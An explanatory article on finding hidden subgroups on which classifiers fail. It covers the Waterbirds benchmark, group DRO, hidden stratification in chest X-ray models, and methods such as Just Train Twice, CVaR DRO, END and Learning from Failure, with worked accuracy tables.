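# Finding the groups a classifier fails on when nobody has labelled them

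## What is a hidden minority group, and why does average accuracy conceal it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on labelled examples and usually judge it by its average accuracy, the share of new examples it gets right. That figure can be high even when the classifier fails on nearly every example in some small, recognisable group. If nobody has recorded which examples belong to that group, nobody can compute the accuracy on it, and the failure goes unnoticed.

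The standard illustration is an artificial dataset called Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting each one onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The table gives the resulting counts, as listed in *SAGE* (2026). The last column gives the test accuracies that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) measured for an ordinary neural network in *Just Train Twice*.

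| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of a rule that reads only the background | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 96.3% |
| All, weighted by share | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% | 97.3% |

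The rule in the fourth column predicts "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" otherwise, regardless of the bird. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, and wrong on the other 240.

Here, the background is a *spurious attribute*, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A classifier that uses it to predict the label is taking a *shortcut*. A *group* is the set of examples that share one class label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The *minority groups* are the small groups in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Group annotations* are labels that identify each example's group, and a minority group is hidden when the data has no group annotations.

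Trained networks seldom do as badly as the background rule, but they can come close. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, their network had 93.8% average test accuracy and 6.7% on its worst group. After 300 passes, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. By then the network classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups, so even a developer with group annotations for the training set would have found no errors in it.

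The average moves so little because it weights each group by its size. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the data, so if the network in the last column of the table got every one of them wrong, its average would fall only from 97.3% to about 96.5%. The Waterbirds test set would expose this failure, because it splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds. But Sagawa and colleagues reweight the groups to their training proportions when they report an average, which imitates the usual case, in which test data come from the same skewed source as the training data.

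### Worst-group accuracy and group DRO

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimises the average loss over all $N$ training examples:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_N(\theta)}{N}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and $\ell_k(\theta)$ is the loss on example $k$, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Nothing in the formula refers to groups. The measure that does is the worst-group error,

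$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x) \neq y] \;\big|\; g\big],$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups, $x$ an input, $y$ its label and $f_\theta(x)$ the network's prediction. In words: compute the error rate inside each group and keep the largest. *Worst-group accuracy* is one minus this number. The background rule has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

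Someone who has group annotations can train against the worst case directly. Group distributionally robust optimization, or *group DRO*, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the mean of the losses $\ell_k(\theta)$ over the training examples in group $g$. In practice the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group in proportion to the loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and then updates the network by an amount that depends on the group's weight.

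The group DRO objective does little by itself for a large network. Once the network fits every training example, the worst group's training loss is close to zero, so there is nothing left to correct. Under ordinary settings, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds. With stronger regularization (a penalty on large parameters, or stopping training early) and a search over settings, it reached 91.4%, while standard training reached 63.7% in the same search.

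Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. A discovery method has to guess those labels, so Liu and colleagues treat group DRO as an oracle. Its score is roughly what a method without annotations could reach if its guesses were perfect.

### The chest-drain case

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, but the case that gave *hidden stratification* its name comes from real chest X-rays. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can kill if untreated, and the common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on the image. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) studied a public reproduction of CheXNet, a well-known X-ray classifier, on 112,120 images labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed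 were in patients without a drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set as "drain" or "no drain".

The pneumothorax classifier had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, who have the most to gain from a detector.

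Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use "hidden stratification" for any data with unrecognised subsets that affect how a model trains or performs, whether or not a shortcut is the cause. They produced the effect in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs sorted into broad classes and finer subclasses, by removing three quarters of the dolphins from the training set. Accuracy on the broad class of marine mammals fell by 4 points, while accuracy on dolphins fell by 14.

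It is harder to determine how much of the X-ray gap comes from the drain, because small untreated pneumothoraces are faint and radiologists often miss them too. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) distinguish subsets that are inherently hard to classify from those that suffer because they are rare in the training data. Group labels can fix only the failures caused by rarity.

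Later work supports the drain explanation. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found that CheXNet was poor at detecting collapsed lungs in patients without drains, and did better as the share of cases with drains rose. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* found a drain bias in detectors trained only on public data, strong enough in some subgroups that the detectors could not tell sick patients from healthy ones. But *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial detector whose training labels covered 124 findings, including drains, and found that it did no worse on patients without them. Most of the team worked for the product's maker, and the test images came from the same population as the training images, so this is weaker evidence than an outside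 trial would be. Still, it fits the general pattern that a shortcut is much easier to deal with once somebody has identified and labelled it.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the usual medical check, splitting the validation data by recorded attributes, cannot detect failures tied to unrecorded properties of the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the records available to developers. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also remains large. On CheXpert, a set of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.8% average accuracy for a standard model and 31.2% on its worst group.

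### The other benchmark datasets

Most research on hidden groups uses Waterbirds and three other datasets whose groups are known, so that researchers can withhold the group annotations from a method and then use them to check its results.

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity portraits, and the task is to classify whether the person is blond. The spurious attribute is gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

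MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*) in the second sentence, because these words are common in contradictions.

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or not. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a religion or race.

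The next table gives the accuracies that Liu and colleagues report, average first and worst group second.

| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% / 57.4% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

Their 72.6% for standard training on Waterbirds is higher than the 60.0% above because they chose the training settings that did best on the worst group in a validation set, which is a set of examples held out for tuning.

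A classifier can do worst on a group that isn't the smallest. In MultiNLI, the smallest group has 1,521 training pairs, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation. A model trained in the standard way classifies 80.4% of such pairs correctly. It does worst on neutral pairs with a negation, even though there are more of them in the training data (1,992).

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) note in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that two versions of CivilComments are in use. One has four groups (toxic or not, any identity mentioned or none). The other, which Liu and colleagues use to score their models, keeps eight identities separate, giving sixteen overlapping groups. Worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable. For group DRO, LaBonte and colleagues quote 80.4% on the four-group version, whereas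 the table has 69.9%.

Group DRO is best read as a strong reference score, because a method can pass it without having identified the groups better than the annotations do. Li and colleagues, whose method uses no group labels, report worst-group accuracy slightly above group DRO on Waterbirds (93.1%) and CelebA (89.1%), and below it on MultiNLI (75.3%). They also list 80.5% on CivilComments against 69.9% for group DRO, but that 69.9% is the sixteen-group figure, so the apparent lead may come from the choice of version. On Waterbirds, their method also has the advantage of making its corrections on the validation set, which has 133 waterbirds on land and 133 on water, whereas group DRO learns from a training set with 56 on land and 1,057 on water.

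Groups can be useful even if they are only approximately right. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained a classifier with group DRO using a related attribute, wearing lipstick, in place of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the true attribute and 37.8% with standard training. The approximate groups recovered most of the benefit, which is a good part of the reason to try to discover groups.

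### Embeddings, and how to score a discovered group

Many discovery methods work on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a network uses to represent inputs, with similar inputs getting nearby lists. A classifier computes a series of these lists, layer by layer, and its last layer turns the final list into a score for each class. That final list, the output of the next-to-last layer, is called the *penultimate-layer features*. It can contain information that isn't needed to predict the label. For example, two gulls may be assigned the same class but have different features because one stands in front of trees.

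Every method outputs a set of examples suspected of belonging to a hidden group. Where the true groups are known, researchers can score that set. *Precision* is the share of the set that belongs to the true group. *Recall* is the share of the true group that the set contains. *Enrichment* is how many times more common the group is in the set than in the training data.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives an idealised case that shows how precision, recall and enrichment are related. A classifier predicts the bird type that matches the background on 98% of images and the opposite type on the other 2%. On the Waterbirds training set, it would misclassify about 235 of the 240 birds in the two minority groups and about 91 of the 4,555 others. If those 326 errors are the discovered set, precision is 235/326, or 72%, and recall is 235/240,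 or 98%. The minority groups make up 5% of the training data and 72% of the discovered set, so enrichment is 72/5, or about 14.

None of these numbers is enough on its own. A method that returned the whole training set would have perfect recall, but its enrichment would be 1, no better than picking examples at random. Precision would be perfect for a method that returned a single landbird on water, even though it missed the other 239 minority-group birds.

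Evidence for a hidden group comes from three sources. The first is the classifier's errors, since a shortcut fails on the minority groups by definition. Just Train Twice (Liu et al.) starts from these errors. The second is the embeddings, where the members of a group may form their own cluster. GEORGE (Sohoni et al.) is based on this assumption. The third is language. A *slice* is a set of examples that share a describable characteristic, such as "waterbirds in front of trees", and a method can search for slices with unusually many errors and return the description along with the examples.

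## Can a model's early training errors reveal the group?

Partway through training, a network makes a disproportionate number of its errors on the minority groups. By the end of training, it can classify every training image correctly, leaving no errors to examine. Just Train Twice (JTT), the 2021 method of Liu and colleagues, uses the early errors in place of group annotations.

### The algorithm

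JTT trains two networks, one after the other:

1. Train a first network on the whole training set in the standard way, and stop after $T$ epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.
2. Run that network on the same training set and collect every example it misclassifies. These examples are the *error set*, $E$.
3. Build a second training set that contains each example in the error set $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
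4. Train a second network on this larger set, again in the standard way. The second network is the finished classifier.

Repeating an example $\lambda$ times has the same effect as multiplying its loss by $\lambda$, so the second network minimises

$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{k \in E} \ell_k(\theta) + \sum_{k \notin E} \ell_k(\theta).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is standard training. With a large $\lambda$, a few hundred images can dominate a dataset of several thousand.

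Liu and colleagues chose $T$ and $\lambda$ by trying several combinations and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group annotations, so JTT still needs those annotations for validation, though not for training. They settled on $T = 60$ and $\lambda = 100$ for Waterbirds, $T = 1$ and $\lambda = 50$ for CelebA, and $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 6$ for both text datasets. Because Waterbirds is small, the difference in training length is less extreme when measured in network updates than in epochs. Sixty passes through Waterbirds in batches of 64 images take about 4,500 updates, and one pass through CelebA in batches of 128 takes about 1,300.

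The table gives worst-group test accuracies from the 2021 experiments. The fifth column is the share of the gap between standard training and group DRO that JTT closed, and the last is the change in average accuracy relative to standard training.

| Dataset | Standard training | JTT | Group DRO | Gap closed | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% | −4.0 points |
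| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% | −7.6 points |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% | −3.8 points |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% | −1.5 points |

The CivilComments result makes JTT look slightly better than it should, because group DRO is a weaker reference there than on the other datasets. Group DRO cannot handle the sixteen overlapping groups used for scoring, so Liu and colleagues trained it on the four-group version.

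Later methods have improved on these scores, in some cases only slightly. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports a mean worst-group accuracy over the four datasets of 77.4% for JTT and 78.6% for AFR, a 2023 successor. It wrongly lists JTT as needing no group annotations for validation. The progress is clearer on Waterbirds, where Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, reached 91.9% by training on a tenth of the images, selected partly by the losses of a first network trained to exaggerate the shortcut.

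### When to stop the first network

The error set is useful only if the first network has learned the shortcut but not yet much else. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* that the error set grows towards the whole training set if the network's training time $T$ is too short, and shrinks towards nothing if $T$ is too long.

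On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied $T$, the number of epochs they trained the first network, between 20 and 100 and measured the second network's worst-group accuracy. This accuracy was high when $T$ was between 40 and 60, and lower when $T$ was smaller or larger.

Those numbers are specific to their training settings. For JTT on Waterbirds, they used a learning rate (the size of each update) of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate they used for standard training, and a heavy penalty on large parameters. With the faster settings of Sagawa and colleagues, a network had learned the shortcut after one epoch. Anyone who uses JTT on new data therefore has to find again the stage of training when errors reveal the group.

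Errors on data that the network has not trained on can reveal the group without relying on the early-training window. AFR, the method of Qiu and colleagues, trains a network to the end on 80% of the training data, then gives more weight to the examples in the remaining 20% that the network does badly on. This works because a fully trained network still does much worse on new minority-group examples than on new majority-group ones.

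### Why networks learn the shortcut first

In 2021, Liu and colleagues left open the question of why networks rely so consistently on the shortcut early in training. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 have partly answered it.

To measure the order of learning directly, Fazla and Hashemi trained a network on Waterbirds and, every few epochs, tested it on images of landbirds on land in three forms: the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The scores for the background alone settled much sooner than those for the bird alone. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports the same order on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green whose colour is correlated with the label. The network learned colour at the start of training, and the digit became dominant only later. Random noise in the images made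 the network depend more on colour, and smaller training batches made it depend less. The useful window for JTT probably depends on such factors too.

Fazla and Hashemi also prove a theorem that amounts to a best case for JTT. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious feature and of the *core* feature, the one that really determines the label. Suppose that

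$$\beta^s (2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

Then there is an initial period of training in which the expected loss is below $\log 2$ on every majority-group example and above $\log 2$ on every minority-group example. A network's loss is $\log 2$ when it gives two classes equal probability, so an error set collected during that period would contain all the minority-group examples and no others. On Waterbirds $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the condition holds if the background is at least about 1.1 times as strong a feature as the bird. But the theorem does not specify how to measure strength, and its proof replaces the network with a simplified, nearly linear model of how networks train.

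*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) avoids that simplification but studies an artificial problem. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values are equal, so neither value alone gives any information about the label. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label in most examples. The paper analyses a two-layer network trained with ordinary gradient updates on random batches.

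At first, the network's weights on the true feature and on the shortcut both grow by a constant factor per step. The shortcut has a head start of order $\sqrt{d}$, because a feature that predicts the label by itself gets larger early updates. Soon the predictions depend only on the shortcut. The majority-group examples then have a small loss and contribute little to further updates, so the weights on the true feature almost stop growing. If the minority groups are rare enough, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups, even after enough training for the network to have learned the true rule if there had been no shortcut.

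In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, when the minority groups are more common, the network later learns the true rule, with some neurons handling the rule and others still handling the shortcut. They conclude that in JTT, $T$ must be at least as long as the opening phase, in which the network comes to rely on the shortcut. If the first network is stopped before that phase ends, its errors may have little to do with the minority groups.

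### What the error set contains

Both theorems describe a first network whose errors nearly all come from the minority groups. The error sets that Liu and colleagues collected are much more mixed. The next table shows how well those sets captured the group on which standard training does worst.

| Dataset | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Share of training data | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
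| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | 15.9 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 10.4 |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.2 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments mentioning Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 8.6 |

The error sets have high recall but low precision. About one in five images in the Waterbirds error set shows a waterbird on land, and about one in 45 pairs in the MultiNLI error set is a neutral pair with a negation. The MultiNLI error set contains roughly 30% of the training data, so no group in it could have an enrichment much above 3.

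For Waterbirds, the published figures are enough to estimate the size of the error set and how many images it contains from each group. A recall of 87.5% means the set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Those 49 are 19.1% of the set, so it has about 257 images. Any other group's share of the error set is its share of the training data times its enrichment. Landbirds on water, for instance, make up 3.8% × 6.97, or about 27%, which is about 69 images. These results are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

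| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in the error set | Share of the group captured | Share of the second training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 88% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.97 | 69 | 37% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 13% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.1% | 13% |

About half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a network that has not trained for long tends to predict "landbird" whatever the background. The same tendency helps with landbirds on water, and the first network gets nearly two thirds of them right even though the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The two minority groups together make up 46% of the error set, which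 contains 49% of all their images. For Garg and colleagues' idealised classifier, which goes by the background, these figures would be 72% and 98%.

This also limits how far a proof in *NeuronTune* (2025) applies. The proof shows that, within each class, more than half of the misclassified examples come from the minority group if the shortcut holds for over three quarters of the examples and the model's predictions are not too noisy. In the JTT error set, the minority group accounts for 69 of the 73 landbirds but only 49 of the 185 waterbirds. A first network that is still biased towards the more common class doesn't fit the proof's assumptions.

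The other datasets show the same mixture. By the same calculation, about three quarters of the CelebA error set are blond women, for whom the shortcut works. On CivilComments, enrichment is between 8.4 and 8.6 for all eight groups of toxic comments and below 0.1 for all eight groups of non-toxic comments. The first network must have classified nearly every comment as non-toxic, so its errors identified the rarer class but gave almost no information about which identity a comment mentions. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the classes does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

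The last column of the Waterbirds table suggests why such an impure set can help so much. With $\lambda = 100$, landbirds on land drop from 73% of the training data to 13%, and the groups end up much closer in size. A rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the original training images but on only about 61% of the second training set. Always answering "waterbird" would be right on 64% of that set, so the second network has little to gain from the background shortcut.

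Two experiments on Waterbirds support this reading. In the first, Liu and colleagues removed all the waterbirds on water from the error set. This left only birds on the "wrong" background, which belong in the set under the theory, and four landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. One plausible reason is that the network can then use the shortcut in reverse, since about 71% of the images in the second training set show a bird on the "wrong" background if $\lambda$ stays at 100. The fall might be smaller if $\lambda$ were tuned again.

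The second experiment replaced each image in the error set with another from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. JTT's performance therefore depends on how many images from each group are in the error set, and hardly at all on which ones. JTT works more by correcting the proportions of the groups than by identifying difficult images, and it can correct them without separating one group from another.

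### Why a fixed set did better than a changing one

An older method also trains on high-loss examples without group annotations. It minimises the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of the training set. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the theorem above.)

$$L_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta) = \max_{S \,:\, |S| = \alpha N} \; \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{k \in S} \ell_k(\theta)$$

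Here $S$ ranges over all subsets that contain a fraction $\alpha$ of the $N$ training examples, and the maximum picks the subset with the highest losses. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the examples, this quantity is an upper bound on the worst group's average loss. CVaR DRO is attractive in theory because lowering this bound doesn't require group labels.

In practice, CVaR DRO raised worst-group accuracy much less than JTT did. Liu and colleagues measured its worst-group accuracy at 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. The MultiNLI result is about the same as with standard training.

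CVaR DRO differs from JTT mainly in that it selects its examples again at every step, using the losses of the network it is currently training. As the network improves on the selected examples, their losses fall and others take their place. On Waterbirds, the method worked best with $\alpha = 0.2$, or about 960 images. Since the minority groups have only 240 images between them, at least three quarters of any such selection must come from the majority groups. The selection also included a widely varying share of the waterbirds on land, dropping to 20% at some points in training, while the JTT error set contained almost 90% of them throughout. On CelebA, the best $\alpha$ selected exactly as many images as there are in the smallest group, blond men. Blond men made up a slightly larger share of this selection than of the JTT error set, but the selection included only 13% of them.

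Liu and colleagues tested whether the reselection itself was to blame by changing JTT to recompute the error set every $K$ epochs from the second network's current errors. They retuned the settings for each $K$.

| Accuracy on Waterbirds | $K = 10$ | $K = 20$ | $K = 30$ | $K = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 77.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| Average | 89.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |

Frequent updates lower worst-group accuracy by around ten points or more. Liu and colleagues conclude that holding the set fixed is critical, at least on Waterbirds, but the variants with $K = 30$ and $K = 50$ did at least as well on the worst group as ordinary JTT, which reached 86.7%. The harm seems to come from changing the set before the network has had time to learn from it. The first network's errors are also preferable because it made them while relying mainly on the shortcut. The second network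 has trained on data in which the shortcut is nearly useless, so its remaining errors may have nothing to do with the background.

### Mislabelled examples

The most serious objection to JTT is that it can't distinguish a mislabelled image from one on which the shortcut fails. If someone has labelled a landbird on land as a waterbird, a reasonably good first network will predict "landbird". JTT will count this as an error and repeat the image a hundred times with its wrong label.

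*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee et al., 2022) tested this by flipping a random share of the training labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies for standard training, JTT and the paper's own method, END.

| Dataset and method | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
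| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA, standard training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA, END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

JTT is already worse than standard training when 10% of the Waterbirds labels are wrong, and at 20% its *average* accuracy is 13.5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A rough count shows how this can happen. At 20% noise, about 960 labels are wrong, four times the number of minority-group images. If the first network misclassifies nearly all of those 960 images and some 200 correctly labelled ones, then with $\lambda = 100$ about four fifths of the labels in the second training set are wrong, and the second network learns to give the opposite of the right answer.

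The problem also occurs with text. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) reports that JTT does badly on MultiNLI after random label flips, even at low noise rates. The noise level is plausible, since Oh and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of the labels in some human-annotated image datasets are wrong.

END keeps the two-stage design but changes how it selects the examples to repeat. It picks the ones on which the first network is least certain, as measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities, rather than the ones the network misclassifies. Entropy is highest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. The calculation doesn't use the example's label, so a wrong label can't raise the score directly, though it could do so indirectly if the network started to memorise wrong labels during training. To reduce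 this risk, Oh and colleagues use a loss function that limits the influence of any single label, a penalty on overconfident predictions, and an average over several snapshots of the network.

For a simple linear model, wrong labels are provably no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the data as a whole, but they are more common among the examples with the highest loss. On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, minority groups made up to 30% of the examples that END selected, about six times their 5% share of the training data. The same noise would have made the JTT error set useless. Without noise, END does about as well as JTT.

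An alternative is to correct the labels first. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) does this using the labels of examples with similar embeddings, and assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) find in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that nearest-neighbour correction becomes unreliable when the wrong labels are concentrated in the minority groups, even if the overall noise rate is moderate.

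Such a correction could be risky for minority groups in general. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of Waterbirds images that have very similar embeddings and matching backgrounds, even though the birds look quite different. The neighbours of a waterbird on land may therefore be mostly landbirds on land, in which case a vote among them would replace a correct label with a wrong one.

Other remedies use group annotations. Jo and colleagues build a reference set from annotated validation examples, giving extra weight to the minority groups. They then estimate how much adding weight to each training example would increase the total change needed to turn the training data into the reference set. An example with score $f_k$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-f_k/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Mislabelled examples should fit the reference set badly and so receive little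 weight. Jo and colleagues report better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, whether the label noise is uniform or concentrated in minority groups.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) likewise relies on a carefully labelled set with known groups. Its method gave mislabelled minority-group examples weights close to zero, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the other held-out labels were corrupted. Both methods solve the noise problem for someone who already knows the groups, but they don't help to discover an unknown group.

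General-purpose protection against label noise may also favour large groups. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested noise-resistant training on an image dataset with a 30% minority group, measuring calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Calibration held up for the majority group until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but suffered for the minority group even at low noise rates.

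### Examples that are merely hard

Correctly labelled examples can also cause trouble if the first network misclassifies them for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) built a dataset by pasting objects from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, onto backgrounds at three sizes and in two positions. The hard groups had small objects on random backgrounds. Most training images came from easy groups, with larger objects on their original backgrounds.

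JTT, which uses the first network's errors in place of known groups, lowered accuracy on the hard groups from 57.6% with standard training to 46.5%. It also lowered accuracy on the easy groups by about 14 points. Knowing the groups did improve accuracy on the hard ones, which averaged about 62% when Fatima and colleagues trained a network in the standard way on equal numbers of images from every group.

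## How else can a model's mistakes be turned into group labels?

JTT depends on stopping its first network's training at the right moment. Learning from Failure, EIIL, XRM and SELF also exploit a model's reliance on the shortcut, but each does so differently.

### Learning from Failure: a network that stays biased

*Learning from Failure* (LfF; Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) doesn't require choosing a stopping time. It trains two networks side by side on the same batches. The first, $f_B$, is meant to learn the shortcut and as little else as possible. The second, $f_D$, is the final classifier, and it trains mainly on the examples that are hard for $f_B$.

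To keep $f_B$ biased, Nam and colleagues change its loss. The usual cross-entropy loss (CE) on an example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. They replace it with *generalized cross-entropy*,

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^{q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1,$$

which approaches $-\log p$ as $q$ approaches zero. Its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $p^q$:

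$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p^{q}\, \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial \theta}.$$

The next table shows this for $q = 0.7$, the value used in the paper. "Pull" is the size of the gradient with respect to the network's score for the correct class, and it equals $1 - p$ under cross-entropy.

| Probability given to the correct label | Pull under cross-entropy | Factor $p^{0.7}$ | Pull under GCE |
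|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Under cross-entropy, an example that the network gets badly wrong ($p = 0.01$) contributes about ten times as much to the gradient as one that it gets comfortably right ($p = 0.9$). Under GCE, the badly wrong example contributes less than half as much as the comfortably right one. A waterbird on land that $f_B$ mistakes for a landbird therefore does little to change $f_B$, however long training lasts.

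The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by its *relative difficulty*:

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_D(x), y)}.$$

Suppose $f_B$ assigns probability 0.05 to the correct label of a minority-group image and $f_D$ assigns it 0.6. The losses are 3.00 and 0.51, so the weight is 0.85. For a majority-group image with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.8, the losses are 0.02 and 0.22, so the weight is 0.08, about a tenth as large. Nam and colleagues keep the weights stable by computing them from running averages of the losses.

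These weights change throughout training. Liu and colleagues found that a similar kind of updating did harm in JTT, when they recomputed the error set every few epochs. One difference is that LfF never applies the weights to $f_B$, so the biased network keeps learning from the original, skewed data, and its losses can still indicate the minority groups after $f_D$ has improved.

The special loss is essential to LfF. Nam and colleagues used a version of Colored MNIST in which each of the ten digits had its own colour in 99% of the training images. On test images whose colour was unrelated to the digit, standard training reached 50.3% accuracy and LfF reached 74.0%. When they trained $f_B$ with plain cross-entropy instead, LfF's accuracy fell to 49.9%. With plain cross-entropy, $f_B$ learns part of the digit task along with the colours, so its losses separate the groups less well.

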